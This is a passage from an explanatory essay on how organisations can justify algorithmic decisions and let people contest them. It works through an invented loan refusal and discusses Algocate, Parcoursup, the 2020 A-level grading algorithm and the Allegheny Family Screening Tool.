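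Dates make such reasons easier to check. Suppose that before the test, the lender wrote a policy of keeping an input only if it prevented at least two defaults per thousand loans. The address rule prevented three and passed, but it would have failed if it had prevented only one. If the lender had written the policy after seeing the result, it could have picked a threshold that the rule met. An honest record also includes the options that the lender rejected and the evidence against its choice. People who write their reasons later have little incentive to look for these.

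Tajouri and colleagues allow a justification to appeal to a norm that played no part in a system's design, provided the system complies with that norm. For example, a later study might show that the address rule protects recent movers from taking on debts they can't repay. That would count in the rule's favour now, but the lender could not present this benefit as its reason for adopting the rule or as evidence that it had been careful.

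### Making the lender answer to a norm

Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer designed a system called Algocate to respond to applicants' objections, which a document cannot do. A person can challenge a decision and receive evidence for and against it. In Henin and Le Métayer's view, a justification has to appeal to something outside the decision system, such as a legal or ethical norm.

Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a refused borrower. The lender cites a policy, based on consumer credit rules, against lending to anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 45%. The borrower replies that a new permanent job will raise her income. The lender answers that the rule exists to prevent excessive debt and that lenders must treat all applicants alike. This answer identifies the norm and its purpose, so the borrower can argue that refusing someone with a secure job does not serve that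 purpose. But it doesn't address her point that the lender's figure for her income is out of date.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules for such exchanges. A person may challenge the input, the algorithm or the output, and she and the organisation take turns presenting arguments. An unsupported assertion is the weakest kind of argument, and either party can force the other to support an assertion by asserting the opposite. Arguments based on facts the system used are generally the strongest, although those facts can also be wrong. The exchange ends when one party has no sufficiently strong reply, which decides the appeal.

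The loan applicant might first claim that the lender should not have refused her. The lender would have to justify its refusal by citing her 44 points and the cut-off of 60. She could then produce a bank statement showing that she made both payments on time. That would raise her score to 64, and the lender would lose unless it could discredit the statement. If the payments really were late, she could argue that counting an address is unfair, which Dignum and colleagues recognise as an argument from values. The lender would reply that its policy allows any input that prevents at least two defaults per thousand loans. Someone would then have to decide which argument is stronger.

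According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Algocate is hard to use in practice because it needs a complete logical statement of the norms and a ranking of how strong different arguments are. If the lender supplies both, it can rank its own policy above any appeal to fairness, so applicants who make such appeals will always lose. Dignum and colleagues say the permitted arguments depend on the context and on the institution's policies and legal norms, but add that people could contest the list of permitted arguments. They propose their system without reporting a trial with real applicants.

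University admissions in France show what can go wrong when universities and applicants have no real exchange. Since 2018, the national platform Parcoursup has matched school-leavers to courses. Tajouri and colleagues report that a single department may receive 500 to 1,000 appeals a year, and that some universities send standard replies which their legal and academic staff prepared in advance. The head of one psychology department admitted that relying on grades and not motivation was "more practical and more protective for teaching teams". The ministry defends the system as lawful, which most rejected students do not dispute. They believe good marks should earn them a place on the course they want, and a legal argument gives them no reason to think otherwise.

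Tajouri and colleagues conclude that a justification needs to win the recipient's reasoned acceptance but does not always need to cite an external norm. This explains why the ministry's replies fail, but acceptance is a risky measure of success. Some people accept bad reasons from a persuasive writer, and others reject good reasons because they wanted the place. A stated norm at least lets a third person check the decision against it.

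### Justifying a whole system in public

If an applicant objects to the norm itself, an appeal about her own case may be the wrong place to settle the matter. Pamuk wants governments to provide what she calls system-level justification, a public defence of the whole arrangement of data, algorithm, staff and outcomes. She lists five things that officials could justify:

1. the decision in an individual case
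2. the algorithm or decision rule
3. the choice of what the system optimises
4. how, and how well, the developers trained it to do so
5. its effects on different people and on relations between them

Counterfactuals and disclosures about the model address the first two. Pamuk would concentrate on the other three, because officials can defend those choices in ordinary moral and political language even when nobody can understand the patterns in the model. She discusses an American programme that uses AI to search foreign students' social media posts for signs that they support terrorism, so that the government can revoke their visas. She would ask officials how the developers defined "terrorist", whose posts they trained the system on, and how they weighed a wrongly revoked visa against a missed sympathiser.

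Pamuk says that existing law is not enough as a standard for judging officials' answers, because a new algorithm, like a new budget or welfare policy, benefits some people at the expense of others. She therefore argues that citizens should debate the standard through hearings, legislatures, the press and protest. She rejects Binns's requirement that officials give only reasons that nobody could reasonably reject, because it leaves citizens too little room to disagree. In her view, officials may give partisan reasons if citizens can question those officials and impose consequences on them.

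Her best example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in 2020, after the government cancelled the exams, which decide university places in much of the United Kingdom. It used each school's past grades and its teachers' ranking of their pupils. In a simplified case, if 5% of a school's earlier maths students got an A, a class of 20 gets one A. If the teachers expected three, the pupils they ranked second and third drop to a B, however good their work was. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

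Such a pupil could have learned from a counterfactual only that she needed a higher rank or a different school. Pamuk argues that the government's justification was more useful to the public. Officials said they wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages, and people could trace the losses at state schools to those aims. After protests, the government abandoned the algorithm's grades, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Pamuk notes that the algorithm had not broken any anti-discrimination law.

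The case is weaker evidence for system-level justification than Pamuk suggests. Pupils could compare their grades with what their teachers had expected, so many knew something was wrong before they heard any official reason. The algorithm was also a fixed statistical procedure, not machine learning, as she acknowledges. Loan applicants are less able to tell when something is wrong, because they seldom know how a lender treated anyone else. They would need the lender to publish the pattern of its refusals as well as its reasons.

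Her other main case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an unusually open child protection algorithm in Pennsylvania. It gives call screeners a risk score that helps them decide whether to investigate. The county published its methods and much of its data and commissioned outside evaluations. Researchers still disagree about whether the tool is fair. The designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting its recommendations. Others argued that it discriminates against poor families.

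According to Pamuk, the county never publicly defended its goals and trade-offs to the families most affected. A public defence would not settle whether the tool is biased, which is partly a factual question. But some of the disagreement depends on whether people judge the tool's scores or the decisions staff make with them, and on how many needless investigations are acceptable to find one child in danger. County officials could state their position on both questions, and families could challenge it.

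### What happened in one person's case

The main objection to system-level justification, which deliberately sets aside the individual case, is that a parent under investigation might hear all of it and still not know why the county chose her family. An official can defend a sound policy while a clerk's mistake goes unnoticed. Australia's AI ethics framework, as quoted in the University of Melbourne publication Pursuit, calls for "an efficient process" by which a person can challenge an algorithm's use or output, and a public hearing about a policy does not provide one.

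Pamuk accepts that her proposal departs from Vredenburgh's right to explanation, which belongs to individuals, but the two can work together. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) also argues that powerful organisations owe explanations to the political community, and describes this duty as complementing an individual right. One of his conditions for the legitimate use of power is that someone who faces an adverse decision can see the evidence and reasons for it and mount a defence. The public can't tell whether officials meet that condition unless individuals receive those reasons.

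Each kind of justification also depends on the other. A reviewer hearing one person's appeal needs a standard to apply, and public argument can produce a better one than the organisation would write alone. People debating a policy need evidence of how it works, and individual appeals provide some of it. For example, if 50 applicants prove that a lender wrongly recorded their payments as late, their appeals are evidence of a wider problem than one clerk's mistake.

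Pamuk writes about governments, which voters can remove. Customers have no such power over a private lender, so a regulator might have to require the lender to publish its reasons and respond to criticism. Lazar's argument extends to companies, since he is concerned with anyone who uses computing systems to gain power over others.

### A full answer to the applicant

The loan applicant needs both kinds of answer, and the lender can combine them in one letter. The Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability* sets out what to tell people about a human review, including whom to contact, how long it will take, what the reviewer will consider and how the reviewer will present the decision. The table adds these details to the invented loan figures.

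| Part of the answer | What the lender tells her | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The score | You scored 44 and needed 60. You started with 40 points, gained 20 for your income and 4 for two years at your address, and lost 20 for two missed payments. | The readable formula |
| What would change it | Under the present formula, $32,000 more in yearly income or eight more years at your address would bring you to 60. If both missed payments are errors, you score 64 and we will approve the loan. | Counterfactuals, which the lender calculates from the formula |
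| The source of the address rule | We fitted the formula to 20,000 past loans. Of borrowers with less than three years at their address, 9% defaulted, compared with 5% of those with ten years or more. After allowing for income and missed payments, each year was worth two points. Removing the 50 most influential records hardly changes this. | The datasheet and counts from the training data; influence scores, with a refit to check them |
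| Our reason for using it | We want to avoid loans that borrowers can't repay. Our policy, which we wrote before testing the formula, is to use an input if it prevents at least two defaults per thousand loans. We did not test time in a job, because checking it costs more. | The dated record of design choices |
| The evidence for that reason | In a test on 10,000 other loans, counting the address prevented three defaults per thousand approved. It also turned away 180 recent movers who had repaid. | The assurance argument |
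| How to contest it | Write to our named reviewer, who will reply with reasons within 15 working days. She can correct your record and consider evidence that the formula ignores, such as a hospital letter. If you object to the address rule itself, she will pass your objection to our lending committee, which publishes its replies. | Norm-based review for the individual case; system-level justification for the rule |

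With an opaque model, the lender would have to replace the formula in the first row with a feature attribution and state the reference case it used. It would find the counterfactuals by searching, and they might hold only for the exact changes they describe. The lender could write the last three rows in much the same way, because they concern choices that people made. A readable model makes the letter more reliable, but a lender can give its reasons without one.

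The applicant may find a mistake in her record, or persuade the reviewer that her time in hospital explains the missed payments. If she can do neither, she can still tell the committee that preventing 24 defaults does not justify turning away 180 people who would have repaid, or that the lender should have tested time in a job before penalising people for moving. The committee may disagree with the first objection, but it has no evidence to answer the second because it never ran that test.
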